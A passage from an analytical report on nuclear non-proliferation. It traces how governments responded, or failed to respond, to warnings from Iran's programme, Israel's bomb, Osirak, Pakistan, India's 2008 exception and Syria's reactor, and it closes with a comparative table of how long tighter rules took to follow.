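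The Additional Protocol gives the IAEA no quick way to overcome a refusal of access. The 2015 agreement added a 24-day limit for disputes over access to undeclared sites. If Iran and the agency could not settle a request within 14 days, a commission of the eight parties had seven days to decide what Iran should do, and Iran had three more days to do it. The commission needed only five votes, so the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the EU could outvote Iran, Russia and China.

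Russia and China also could not block the penalty with a veto. If one of the parties told the Security Council that Iran was seriously breaking the agreement, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so one Western government could bring the sanctions back. This "snapback" power expired in October 2025.

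### How officials estimated breakout time

American officials judged the limits mainly by "breakout time", which is how long Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb if it stopped pretending. In simplified form:

breakout time = enrichment work still needed ÷ work the centrifuges can do in a year

The work still needed depends on how enriched the starting material already is. Approximate figures for Iran are:

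| | Work still needed for one bomb | Work per year | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agreement, using a large stock of low-enriched uranium | 1,500 units | 10,000 × 0.9 = 9,000 units | 2 months |
| Under the agreement, using the permitted 300 kg and then natural uranium | 4,200 units | 5,060 × 0.9 ≈ 4,550 units | 11 months |

American officials estimated Iran's breakout time, the time needed to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, at two to three months before the 2015 agreement and at least a year under it. They allowed for the time Iran would need to rearrange pipework and reinstall centrifuges from storage. Much of the increase came from the cap on Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium. Halving the number of centrifuges alone would have raised breakout time only to about four months.

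Breakout time does not include the work of turning the uranium into a weapon, which would take months more. It also assumes that Iran would use plants that inspectors were watching, so it has little bearing on a secret plant. To guard against secret plants, the agreement relied on monitoring the supply of machines and uranium.

### The arguments over the deal

Supporters said a year gave other governments time to notice a breakout and respond, and that inspectors would have better access in Iran than in any other country. They thought the alternatives were a growing programme with fewer inspections, or a war that would destroy buildings but not Iran's nuclear knowledge.

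Critics, including Israel's government and most Republicans in the US Congress, objected most to the deal's expiry dates. President Barack Obama himself said in April 2015 that breakout time could fall almost to zero after about 13 years, once Iran had better centrifuges. Critics also complained that the deal allowed enrichment that the Security Council had ordered Iran to stop, left out missiles, and gave Iran money it could spend on armed groups abroad.

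They also thought 24 days was too long to wait for access. This objection was fairly weak for enrichment, because uranium particles are very hard to clean up. It was stronger for work on a bomb's other parts, because a team testing explosives or running computer models might use no nuclear material and could clear a room in a weekend.

In early 2018 Israeli agents took a large archive of documents on Iran's past weapons work from a warehouse in Tehran. Critics saw the archive as evidence that Iran had kept its knowledge for later use. Most of the documents dated from before 2004, so they did not show that Iran was breaking the 2015 limits. But they helped the IAEA find undeclared places to sample, and in 2019 and 2020 inspectors detected uranium traces that Iran has never credibly explained.

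### The limits unravel

President Donald Trump took the United States out of the agreement on 8 May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran waited a year for European governments to make up for its lost trade. When they could not, it dropped its commitments in stages. It exceeded the limits on stockpile and enrichment level in July 2019 and resumed enrichment at Fordow that November. It began enriching uranium to 20% in January 2021 and to 60% that April.

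Inspectors also lost access. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying modified Code 3.1 and the Additional Protocol, and ended the extra monitoring of its workshops. In June 2022 it removed 27 of the IAEA's cameras. From then on the agency could not say how many centrifuges Iran was making.

Just before the strikes of June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the 25 kg the agency counts as enough for a bomb. Enriching a bomb's worth from 60% to 90% takes only about 75 separative work units. The 5,060 old centrifuges that the agreement had allowed could in theory do that in six days, and by then Iran had thousands of better ones.

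The supporters had the stronger case about the first three years, because the limits held while Iran was getting some of the benefits. The critics were right that Iran could reverse the limits quickly, because it had kept its engineers and put most of its spare machines in storage. Nobody can know whether Iran would have exploited the expiry dates if the United States had stayed in the deal.

### The strikes of June 2025

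On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance over the uranium traces. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. Iran has said the vote gave the attackers a pretext. The vote is unlikely to have caused the attack, because Israel had prepared for much longer than a day, but the timing made inspection look to Iranians like part of the campaign against them.

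The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, Reuters). Iran has not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium, which inspectors could check regularly before the strikes. Iran suspended cooperation after the strikes and has since let inspectors into some undamaged sites, such as the Bushehr power reactor, but not the bombed ones.

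The question of when a state must declare what it builds came up again in June 2025, when Iran told the IAEA about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, shortly before the attack. Inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing started and had to cancel. Seventeen months later, the agency said it "does not know" exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

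### The sanctions return and the war resumes

Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before their power to do so expired, and the UN sanctions returned a month later. The mechanism worked as intended because Russia and China could not veto it. But both countries called the step invalid and refused to recognise the sanctions, which are much weaker when two of Iran's main trading partners ignore them.

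In September 2025, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on steps towards resuming inspections. On 20 November the IAEA's Board voted 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions, to demand that Iran comply "fully and without qualification" (Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (2025)). Iran then declared the Cairo agreement over.

American and Iranian negotiators held three rounds of talks in early 2026. After the last, on 26 February, Oman's foreign minister said a deal was within reach. An official familiar with the talks, cited in the Arms Control Association's *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks*, said Iran had offered to pause enrichment, later match it to its reactors' needs, and accept monitoring. Trump said he was "not happy" with the progress. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, killing Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and other senior officials.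 Iran never published its offer, so it is hard to judge how close the two sides were.

Pakistan helped arrange a ceasefire on 8 April. On 17 June the two governments signed a memorandum that was meant to end the war and allow 60 days to reach a nuclear agreement. They soon disagreed about what it meant for inspections. US Vice President J. D. Vance said inspectors would return, while Iran's foreign ministry said it would deal with the IAEA only under existing safeguards and Iranian law (The Week's *Nuclear inspections, frozen assets, Strait of Hormuz* (2026)).

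The more urgent dispute was over the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for much of the Gulf's oil. Within about two weeks, the United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships there and struck back (Arms Control Association 2026, *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*). The National's *Deadline for US-Iran agreement expires with stalemate set to continue* (2026) quotes an Iranian source who said Tehran believed the 60 days had never begun. The 60-day period ended in August without a deal, and Trump announced more economic pressure (Davenport 2026, *Trump Threatens Economic Warfare on Iran*). By November, Iran was calling the American reply to its latest proposal "inadequate" (Arms Control Association 2026, *Country Resources*).

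### The Board votes to report Iran

On 10 June 2026, a year after the finding of non-compliance, the Board passed another resolution by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions (Stephanie Liechtenstein's *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026)). The Board regretted that Iran had not corrected its non-compliance and called information and access "essential and urgent", the same words it had used about North Korea in 1993. The Western sponsors said they had held back the report to the Security Council in 2025 to give Iran time, and that Iran could still influence what the report would say (UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026)).

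The Board voted 23 to 3 on 9 September to send the report. The same 35 governments had sat on the Board since the previous autumn, so the rise from 19 votes in November means some had changed their minds. Russia, China and Niger voted against all three resolutions.

Russia and China's opposition matters more in the Security Council, where they have vetoes. In a joint statement with Iran, they said the report "lacks a legal basis" and could politicise a technical matter. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) says the Council is unlikely to act. The Council also had few new penalties to threaten, because the earlier sanctions had already returned.

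### The review conference fails

The NPT's members meet about every five years to review the treaty. Their 2026 conference in New York ended on 22 May without agreed conclusions, the third failure in a row.

The main obstacle to agreement at the 2026 NPT Review Conference was a paragraph on compliance in the draft that ended by saying Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused to be named and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its safeguarded sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, chose not to put the draft to a decision, so no country formally blocked it.

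In the closing session, the American representative said that Iran, "a prolific Treaty violator", had held the other members hostage. Iran's representative said that two states with nuclear weapons had attacked a state without them and were now using the conference to distort the facts (United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026)).

In *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, Kimball (2026) puts much of the blame on US demands over Iran, and also criticises the five nuclear-weapon states for removing firm disarmament commitments. In *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, Elbahtimy (2026) says the draft was so diluted by the last day that many of the treaty's usual supporters no longer cared much whether it passed. He still thinks the failure matters, because a treaty's strength depends on its members' continued political support as well as its text.

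Agreement would not have tightened the rules on inspection, because the disputed paragraph called for "full, timely and effective implementation" of obligations that states already had. It gave inspectors no new powers and set no penalty for refusing inspection.

### Can a state refuse inspectors while it is under threat?

By November 2026 Iran and the Western governments were arguing mostly about whether the attacks excused Iran from inspection. The United States, Britain, France and Germany say they did not. Iran's safeguards agreement lasts as long as Iran belongs to the NPT, and the IAEA's current Director General, Rafael Grossi, has written that Iran cannot suspend it "under any circumstances". The agency should normally check uranium enriched to this level every month. At the Board's November meeting, the four governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" and cited Grossi's view that no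 technical obstacle keeps inspectors out of the bombed plants. They also point out that the uranium traces were an issue for six years before the attacks began.

Iran answers that the agency is asking for normal inspections in abnormal circumstances. Reza Najafi, its ambassador to the IAEA, said in November that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect (Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026)). In a letter to the agency, Iran cited the American president's repeated public threats to attack its nuclear sites again. It was also worried about leaks, since the United States had offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's programme. If Iran tells inspectors where its uranium is and the information leaks, its enemies will know where to attack.

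Iranian officials have named several conditions for letting inspectors back. In August Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, asked for an agreed procedure for inspecting sites in wartime, which does not exist (Press TV, *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established*, 2026). In September President Masoud Pezeshkian said Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. On 29 November Eslami said the IAEA could not demand inspections of attacked sites while it was unwilling to condemn the attacks (Rahman, *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*, 2026).

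Iran has a serious point about the bombed plants and the missing uranium, because inspectors could be hurt at the plants and information about the uranium would help an attacker. A wartime procedure could reduce some of these risks, for example by delaying reports of exact locations. Iran's point applies less to undamaged sites, where the Western governments say it has repeatedly delayed visits, and hardly at all to the old uranium traces, which it could explain on paper. Its demand for a condemnation suggests that it is also using access to bargain.

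The NPT has no rule for what happens to inspections when someone attacks the inspected sites, but it does allow a threatened state to withdraw. In November, Iran's parliament debated withdrawal and a possible change in nuclear doctrine (Euronews, *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT*, 2026). On 23 November, Tserkovny (2026), in the Russian magazine Profile, quoted the lawmaker Ebrahim Azizi as saying that withdrawal bills were registered and that members were willing to pass them. As of early December, Iran had not given notice of withdrawal.

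### Why no general rule has followed

Governments have had 24 years of warning about Iran, more than in any earlier case, but have made few general changes to the rules in response. Iran's programme was one reason the suppliers set conditions on enrichment technology in 2011. It has not led to an inspection rule for all states comparable to the Additional Protocol, which was a response to Iraq's programme.

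The strictest rules were written for Iran alone. The 2015 agreement had stronger monitoring than the Additional Protocol, a deadline for access and an automatic penalty, but the parties wrote into it that it set no precedent for other countries. That made it easier to negotiate, because countries such as Brazil and Japan, which enrich uranium themselves, had no reason to oppose limits that would never apply to them. But it also meant that the new inspection powers had no legal basis outside Iran, and they did not survive in Iran once the agreement failed.

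The remaining gaps would also be hard to close by agreement. A compulsory Additional Protocol would have kept inspectors better informed after 2006 and 2021, but the states that refuse it now would still object. General limits on enrichment would need the support of countries that want to keep the option to enrich. Even the United States left that option open in its agreement with Saudi Arabia. Automatic penalties that applied to every state would require the Security Council's permanent members to give up some of their veto power, which they did in 2015 only for Iran and only for ten years.

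Governments also disagree about what the warning was. After the Gulf War, almost all of them accepted that Iraq had cheated and that inspectors needed wider access. The United States and its allies see Iran as a state that defied inspectors for two decades, and they want it to comply with existing rules. Iran says that accepting inspectors did not protect its plants from attack, and it wants a rule against such attacks. The laws of war give special protection to nuclear power stations but not to enrichment plants. The United States, which has bombed Iran's enrichment plants, would have to consent to any binding Security Council rule protecting such plants.

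## Warnings that changed little or loosened the rules

In several cases, governments understood a warning well enough but left the rules unchanged or relaxed them. The earliest case was Israel's bomb, after which the United States gave up the only inspections in place.

### Israel and the understanding of 1969

Israel built a reactor at Dimona, in the Negev desert, with French help. It accepted no IAEA inspectors there but allowed secret American visits about once a year. According to the National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006), Israel had a nuclear device by 1967, and by 1969 American officials thought it had, or soon would have, all the parts of a weapon.

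Israel had promised not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East. In November 1968 Paul Warnke, a senior Pentagon official who was negotiating the sale of Phantom fighter jets to Israel, asked Israel's ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, what that meant. Rabin thought a country introduced a weapon only when it tested or announced one, while Warnke thought having all the parts was enough. The letters that completed the sale let each government keep its own definition.

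The United States could have made the jets conditional on Israel joining the NPT, or at least on Israel accepting Warnke's definition. Burr and Cohen (2014), in *DOD's Paul Warnke Warned in Early 1969*, show that most senior officials wanted to apply such pressure. David Packard, the deputy secretary of defence, wrote in July 1969 that doing nothing "would involve us in a conspiracy with Israel". Henry Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, was less sure. He wrote in a draft memorandum that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself", so it might be enough if Israel kept its weapons secret.

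President Nixon refused to use the jets as leverage. He had already forbidden officials to press other countries to join the NPT, and cancelling the sale would have been politically disastrous at home, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nixon White House opposed Israeli nuclear efforts*. He met Prime Minister Golda Meir alone on 26 September 1969. No record of the conversation has surfaced, but later documents suggest that Meir promised not to test or announce a weapon, and that Nixon agreed to stop pressing Israel.

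In February 1970 Rabin told Kissinger that Israel would not sign the treaty, and the White House then ended the visits to Dimona. The visits had been of little use. The team that went in July 1969 said that Israeli restrictions had prevented a full examination and that Washington was not prepared to support a real inspection. Still, the United States responded to learning that Israel was close to a bomb, or already had one, by reducing its scrutiny.

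Two arguments supported Nixon's choice. A State Department Middle East specialist had warned that only a showdown with Israel was likely to achieve much, and an announced Israeli bomb might have pushed Arab states to seek their own. But because Nixon decided at the start not to withhold the jets, nobody found out what Israel would have accepted to get them. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) now estimates that Israel has about 90 warheads.

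### What the Senate heard about Osirak

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor at Tuwaitha in Iraq, before it started up. Inspectors had found all of Iraq's declared material in place. Twelve days after the attack, Roger Richter, an American who had just resigned from the IAEA section that inspected Iraq, told the US Senate why he thought the inspectors' finding proved very little.

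In testimony published in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Israeli Air Strike* (1981), Richter described an imaginary inspector's trip to Baghdad. Iraq could refuse inspectors of any nationality, and since 1976 all its inspectors had been Soviet or Hungarian. The inspector would give several weeks' notice and could expect to make three visits a year. He could not ask what had happened to 100 tons of uranium concentrate, because safeguards did not yet apply to it. He also could not enter the Italian-supplied "hot cells", shielded rooms where workers could separate plutonium, unless Iraq declared nuclear material there. Richter thought Iraq could turn the concentrate into targets, irradiate them in the reactor between visits and remove them within days.

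The hearing record includes an unsigned reply headed "IAEA comments", but its wording suggests that American officials wrote it and then showed it to the agency. That December, Gruemm, the IAEA's head of safeguards, published his own answer, *Safeguards and Tamuz* (Tamuz was the Iraqi name for the reactor). It considered two ways to cheat.

Iraq could have stolen the reactor's fuel, but it had only about 12 kg of highly enriched uranium, less than half of what the IAEA counts as enough for a bomb. Inspectors planned to come every two weeks once France delivered more. Iraq could also have made plutonium by placing natural uranium in and around the core. Gruemm replied that inspectors would see the rearrangement, that cameras would cover the time between visits, and that Iraq would need several cores of fuel a year, which only France could supply.

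Estimates of how much plutonium the reactor could make varied enormously. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, collects several of them:

| Estimate by | Plutonium per year | Time to make 8 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Richter | 17–24 kg | 4–6 months |
| Gruemm, best arrangement | 8–16 kg | 6–12 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 1 year |
| France | 4 kg | 2 years |
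| Iraq, in 1979 | 2 kg | 4 years |
| CIA, without uranium around the core | 1 kg | 8 years |

The CIA thought that a blanket of uranium around the core could raise its estimate to 10 kg, but that Iraq would struggle to build one without the IAEA or the French noticing.

Gruemm had the better argument about the reactor. Richter had never inspected in Iraq, and he left out the French, who had technicians on the site and controlled the fuel. France had also tried to replace the weapons-grade fuel with fuel enriched to only about 7%. *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (Daragahi, 2021) reports on documents describing secret French plans to keep Iraq from getting the bomb.

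But Richter was right about the rest of the site. He told the senators that the IAEA "does not look for clandestine operations". The unsigned reply defended this practice, saying that inspectors could not reasonably "roam across a country" and that safeguards should not involve searching for suspected activities. So the Senate heard about this gap, which Iraq used in the 1980s, ten years before governments began to close it.

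### Why the hearing led nowhere

In 1981 governments could have asked for access to every building on a nuclear site, or for reports on uranium concentrate, both of which they included in the Additional Protocol in 1997. Instead they were busy with the attack. The IAEA's Board and the Security Council both condemned it, and the Board also expressed confidence in safeguards. It was a poor time to discuss the agency's weaknesses, because the agency was defending itself against a state that had just bombed a reactor under its inspection.

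The United States at first suspended a delivery of fighter jets to Israel but, according to the Wilson Center's *The Israeli Raid Against the Iraqi Reactor*, it softened its position within a week or so and began treating the raid as a political question instead of a legal one. In September 1982 the American delegation walked out of the IAEA after a vote to reject Israel's credentials, and the United States did not fully return until February 1983. By then the dispute was about Israel's place in the agency and no longer about Iraq's nuclear facilities.

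Gruemm raised another problem that nobody took up. He wrote that detection deters a state only if the state expects a penalty. He asked whether the Security Council's penalties were as effective as the inspections, a question North Korea tested in 1993.

### Did the strike delay Iraq?

Reiter argues that the bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor did not substantially delay an Iraqi bomb, although politicians cited it for many years as proof that bombing works. In his view, inspectors or the French would have stopped Iraq making plutonium there anyway. After the attack, by his figures, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Saddam Hussein released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from detention to work on the bomb, and Jafar advised him to stay in the NPT and learn to deceive the inspectors.

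On the other side, Jeremy Tamsett, whom Reiter calls the best defender of the strike, points out that Iraq had to switch to enrichment, which was slow and difficult, and still had no bomb in 1991. In *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983), the CIA also judged that the raid was a significant setback but had probably not changed Iraq's long-term ambitions. Reiter answers that Iraq had not solved weapon design either, so plutonium would not have given it a bomb by 1991.

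Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, draws on newer Iraqi sources and finds some truth in both views. The attack forced Iraq onto a slower technical route, but it also triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. She and Reiter differ most on this last point. He says that Saddam ordered a bomb in December 1979, but his source is the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, a defector whom several people accused of exaggerating, so her account seems safer. It implies that the raid delayed the threat from a reactor that inspectors could watch, but led Iraq to start a weapons programme hidden from them.

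### Pakistan and the Afghan war

American law was much clearer in Pakistan's case. President Carter cut off aid in 1979 over its secret enrichment plant. That December Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, and Pakistan became the main route for American weapons to the Afghan resistance. In 1981 Congress allowed President Ronald Reagan to waive the cutoff for six years, and he promised Pakistan $3.2 billion in aid.

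The evidence kept getting stronger. Battle, in *India and Pakistan*, quotes a 1983 State Department paper that found "unambiguous evidence" of a weapons programme, and notes that Pakistan was importing nuclear-related material from China and elsewhere. Some senators then wanted to stop aid unless the president certified that Pakistan was not developing a bomb, which he could hardly have done truthfully. The Pressler amendment, which Congress passed in 1985, required him to certify only that Pakistan did not *possess* a nuclear device and that American aid would make it less likely to get one.

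The old law had penalised a country for importing enrichment equipment without full safeguards. Under the new test, Pakistan could enrich uranium and make components as long as it did not complete a device. Reagan signed the certificate every year. In 1987 American investigators caught a Pakistani-born Canadian trying to buy special steel for centrifuges. This triggered a separate penalty, which Reagan also waived.

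The last Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989. In October 1990 President George H. W. Bush declined to sign the certification required for aid to Pakistan, and most aid stopped. Pakistan mattered less to the United States by then, but that may not fully explain the decision, because American officials had also come to believe that Pakistan had made bomb cores.

The Reagan administration argued that a well-armed Pakistan would have less need of a bomb, and that aid would give it something to lose. Pakistan refrained from testing a bomb throughout the 1980s but continued to enrich uranium. U.S. officials kept waiving penalties, which gave it little reason to expect any.

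### The tests of 1998

India tested nuclear weapons on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan on 28 and 30 May. Neither country broke a treaty it had joined. But nobody could dispute the evidence, and a 1994 American law required the president to penalise any state that tested a nuclear weapon without being a recognised nuclear-weapon state. President Bill Clinton stopped most aid, arms sales and government credit to both countries and opposed international loans to them.

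The law barred the credit that financed sales of American wheat to Pakistan, a large buyer. Farmers stood to lose those sales, so in July, within two months of the tests, Congress made the first exemption, for farm credit. In October it gave Clinton power to waive other penalties for a year, and he used it the next month, partly because Pakistan was close to defaulting on its debts. President George W. Bush lifted the remaining test-related sanctions on 22 September 2001, 40 months after the tests. Al-Qaeda had attacked the United States eleven days earlier, and the United States again needed Pakistan for a war in Afghanistan.

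The most obvious rule to strengthen was the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which had opened for signature in 1996. It cannot enter into force until India, Pakistan and the United States, among others, ratify it. The Security Council told India and Pakistan to stop testing and join the treaty, but attached no penalties. In October 1999 the US Senate voted against ratifying it. India and Pakistan have not tested since 1998, so the Council got part of what it wanted, though both had already announced that they would stop.

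### An exception for India

After India's 1974 nuclear test, exporters restricted nuclear sales to the country. In July 2005, President Bush and India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, agreed to reverse this. Bush saw India as a partner in a region where China was growing stronger, and India needed uranium.

Bush needed Congress to change American law and the Nuclear Suppliers Group to relax its 1992 rule that buyers accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The group's change required consensus, and Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the last to hold out. They wanted trade to end automatically if India tested again, and they wanted a ban on selling it enrichment and reprocessing technology. After the United States lobbied heavily and India restated its voluntary halt to testing, the members agreed on 6 September 2008 to let suppliers sell to India's inspected civil plants,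 and to meet and consult if India tested.

In return, India promised to put 14 of the 22 power reactors it had built or was building under permanent safeguards by 2014. It also promised to sign an Additional Protocol, match the suppliers' export controls and support talks on a treaty to stop making fissile material for weapons.

Supporters said this brought India closer to the rules. India was never going to join the NPT, because it would have had to give up its weapons first, and 34 years of restrictions had not stopped it from building them. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, thought it was better to have India partly inside the system than completely outside it. India had also been more careful than Pakistan about selling its technology.

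Opponents said the bargain rewarded India for staying outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Other countries had given up nuclear weapons to get civil nuclear trade, and India could now have both. The figure of 14 reactors under safeguards also made the bargain look stronger than it was. Six of them were imported reactors that safeguards already covered or would have covered anyway, so India added eight. It also chose which eight others to leave out.

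The imported uranium could also help the weapons programme indirectly, by freeing domestic uranium for it. A country that mines 300 tonnes of uranium a year but needs 450 for its power reactors has none to spare. If it imports 250 tonnes for its inspected reactors, the uninspected ones need only 200, which leaves 100 tonnes of its own uranium. Irradiating that lightly could produce up to about 90 kg of plutonium, enough for eleven bombs, if the country had enough uninspected reactors to do it.

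It is hard to tell whether India did this. SIPRI's estimate of its arsenal rose from 60–70 warheads in 2009 to about 180 in 2025. But the estimate for Pakistan, which received no exception, rose from 60 to about 170 over the same period. India's promise on export controls was probably worth more than the inspections, since India kept all the plants it needed for weapons free from inspection.

The damage to the rule is easier to see. China soon agreed to build two more power reactors in Pakistan, claiming that an earlier contract covered them. Other suppliers could not easily object after making an exception for India. Pakistan has also blocked talks on the fissile material treaty, citing the exception as one of its reasons.

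### Syria's reactor

On 6 September 2007, a year before the suppliers' decision, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building near the Euphrates at Al Kibar in eastern Syria. American intelligence later identified it as a nearly finished reactor, built with North Korean help and much like the one at Yongbyon. Syria had joined the NPT and was supposed to report a new reactor as soon as it decided to build one.

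Israel had shown the United States photographs from inside the building that spring. Bush later wrote that he favoured diplomacy, backed by the threat of force, but that Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, would not accept it. Neither government told the IAEA before the attack. The United States informed the agency only in April 2008, after Syria had cleared the wreckage and put up another building on the site.

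Inspectors visited once, in June 2008, and found particles of processed uranium. Syria said the uranium came from Israeli missiles, which the IAEA thought unlikely, and refused to let inspectors return or visit three other sites. Syria had no Additional Protocol in force, but the IAEA could have requested a special inspection, as it had in North Korea. Neither ElBaradei nor his successor, Yukiya Amano, requested one.

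It would have been risky because the Board was divided, Syria would probably have refused, and the reactor no longer existed. But there was still the fuel to look for. A reactor of that type needs roughly 50 tonnes of uranium fuel, and nobody has publicly accounted for it.

Amano concluded in May 2011 that the building was "very likely" a reactor. In June the Board found Syria in non-compliance by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions, and reported it to the Security Council, which did nothing. Russia and China had voted against the Board's finding, and Syria was by then sliding into civil war. Inspectors took samples at the three other sites in 2024, 16 years after the IAEA first asked to visit them, and the agency reported the next year that one site had traces of processed uranium.

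### What stood in the way

An ally's importance did the most to weaken the response. The United States was best placed to penalise Israel, Pakistan and India, but each time it cared more about something else it wanted from them. Pakistan comes closest to a test of this, because American policy hardened after the Soviet army left Afghanistan and softened when the United States needed Pakistan again in 2001.

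Commercial interest only partly explains why the rules were loosened. Wheat sales explain the first exemption of 1998, but not the later ones. In 2008 France and Russia were eager to sell reactors to India, which made consensus easier to reach. But the United States pushed hardest, and its companies sold India no reactors in the next decade.

Disputed evidence gave Syria's supporters on the Board a reason to vote no, and it let both sides at the Osirak hearing feel they had won. In other cases, better evidence would not have been enough to tighten the rules. By 1983 American officials had few doubts that Pakistan was seeking nuclear weapons, and in 1998 India's nuclear capability was not in doubt.

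Bombing destroyed the disputed building and removed most of the urgency. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that a strike can create a false sense of security, and suggests that a state with little nuclear industry is more likely to give up afterwards than one with a lot. Syria, which had little, does not seem to have rebuilt, while Iraq, which had more, continued in secret. In both countries, inspectors still could not enter the places that had been closed to them.

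## What the cases share, where they differ and whether the rules worked

Thirteen warnings between 1945 and 2007 gave governments a reason to tighten the nuclear rules. The table gives the number of months from each warning until a group of governments first agreed on a stricter rule ("joint decision") and until that rule first applied anywhere ("in effect").

| Warning | Gap revealed | Proposal waiting? | Months to joint decision | Months to rule in effect | Main resister | Result |
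|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima, Aug 1945 | No international control | No | None | None | Soviet Union | Talks failed |
| China's test, Oct 1964 | No treaty against new nuclear powers | Yes | 44 | 65 | West Germany | NPT |
| Israel's bomb, 1968–69 | A state could arm secretly outside the NPT | Yes | None | None | President Nixon | US visits to Dimona ended |
| India's test, May 1974 | Exports without inspection | Yes | 18 | 44 | France | Suppliers' guidelines |
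| Pakistan's purchases, Mar 1978 | Dual-use items uncontrolled | No | 169 | 169 or slightly more | France, which opposed new meetings | Dual-use list |
| Osirak hearing, June 1981 | Inspectors did not look for undeclared work | No | None | None | Governments defending the IAEA | No change for a decade |
| Evidence on Pakistan, 1983 | Penalties could be waived | Yes | None | None | Reagan administration | Weaker test for aid |
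| Iraq's admission, July 1991 | Undeclared sites out of reach | In part | 7 | 77 | Germany and Japan | Wider inspection powers |
| North Korea's notice, Mar 1993 | A violator could leave the NPT | No | None | None | Iran, Egypt and others | No new withdrawal rule |
| Tests in South Asia, May 1998 | No binding test ban | Yes | None | None | India, Pakistan, US Senate | US penalties soon lifted |
| Iran's hidden plants, Aug 2002 | Enrichment allowed, late declaration | In part | 155, Iran only | None elsewhere | Iran, other enriching states | Limits that later lapsed |
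| Khan's shipment, Oct 2003 | Private traffickers | Yes | 7 | 11 in Pakistan, about 80 in Malaysia | Pakistan | Resolution 1540 |
| Syria's reactor, Sept 2007 | Protocol voluntary, special inspections unused | Yes | None | None | Russia and China | Non-compliance finding only |

Five of the thirteen led to a tighter rule for states in general. In those five, the median wait was 18 months for a joint decision and 65 for a rule in effect. (The suppliers may have applied their guidelines sooner than the table implies, since they kept them secret until 1978.)

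These figures depend on which event we count from and which rule we count to. Full-scope safeguards, which would have covered India's own reactors, became a condition of supply 215 months after India's test. For Iraq, if we count from the Osirak hearing, where Roger Richter described much the same gap, the wait for a first decision grows from 7 months to 128.

### What a visible event changes

The common explanation that governments act when an event is public and hard to deny fits only some of the cases. It fits China's test, India's test and the discoveries in Iraq. But Hiroshima, North Korea's notice of withdrawal and the tests of 1998 were just as undeniable, and none produced a new general rule. Britain also restricted inverters because of intelligence that the public had never seen.

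Nicholas Miller, a political scientist, argues in *Stopping the Bomb* (2018) that the Chinese and Indian tests changed American policy mainly by making officials expect other countries to follow. In 1963 American intelligence analysts judged that India probably would not start a weapons programme if China tested. In 1964, soon after the Chinese test, they put the chances at better than even. Miller says the tests also drew the government's attention and gave officials who already wanted a stricter policy a chance to push for one.

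In *Roundtable XI-9*, Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) debate this argument with Miller. Julia Macdonald finds it curious that analysts grew so much gloomier about events they had been considering for some time. Miller replies that after the tests, analysts could see real reactions, such as the debate in India about building a bomb. Andrew Coe suggests instead that the tests mattered because they exposed gaps in existing policy. China's test showed that a country with modest industry could build a bomb, and India's showed that civil exports could help.

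Coe's reading better explains the content of the new rules, because the suppliers' guidelines dealt with the kind of trade India had exploited. Miller's better explains why officials who already knew about the gap acted only after an explosion.

The attention did not last. By 1969, five years after China's test, President Nixon had little interest in non-proliferation. Matthew Fuhrmann, another participant in the roundtable, wonders whether an administration changes policy only if a test happens during its own term. Miller answers that the NPT, the suppliers' group and the American sanctions laws outlasted the alarm that produced them. The texts did last, but the suppliers stopped meeting three years after India's test.

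### Who had to agree, and who paid

Worked-out proposals were about as common in the cases that produced a general rule (three of five) as in those that produced no stricter rule (four of seven). Having a proposal ready seems to have affected how quickly governments acted more than whether they acted. After Iraq, the IAEA's Board took 7 months to reaffirm powers it already had, but 70 months to agree on a protocol that nobody had drafted beforehand.

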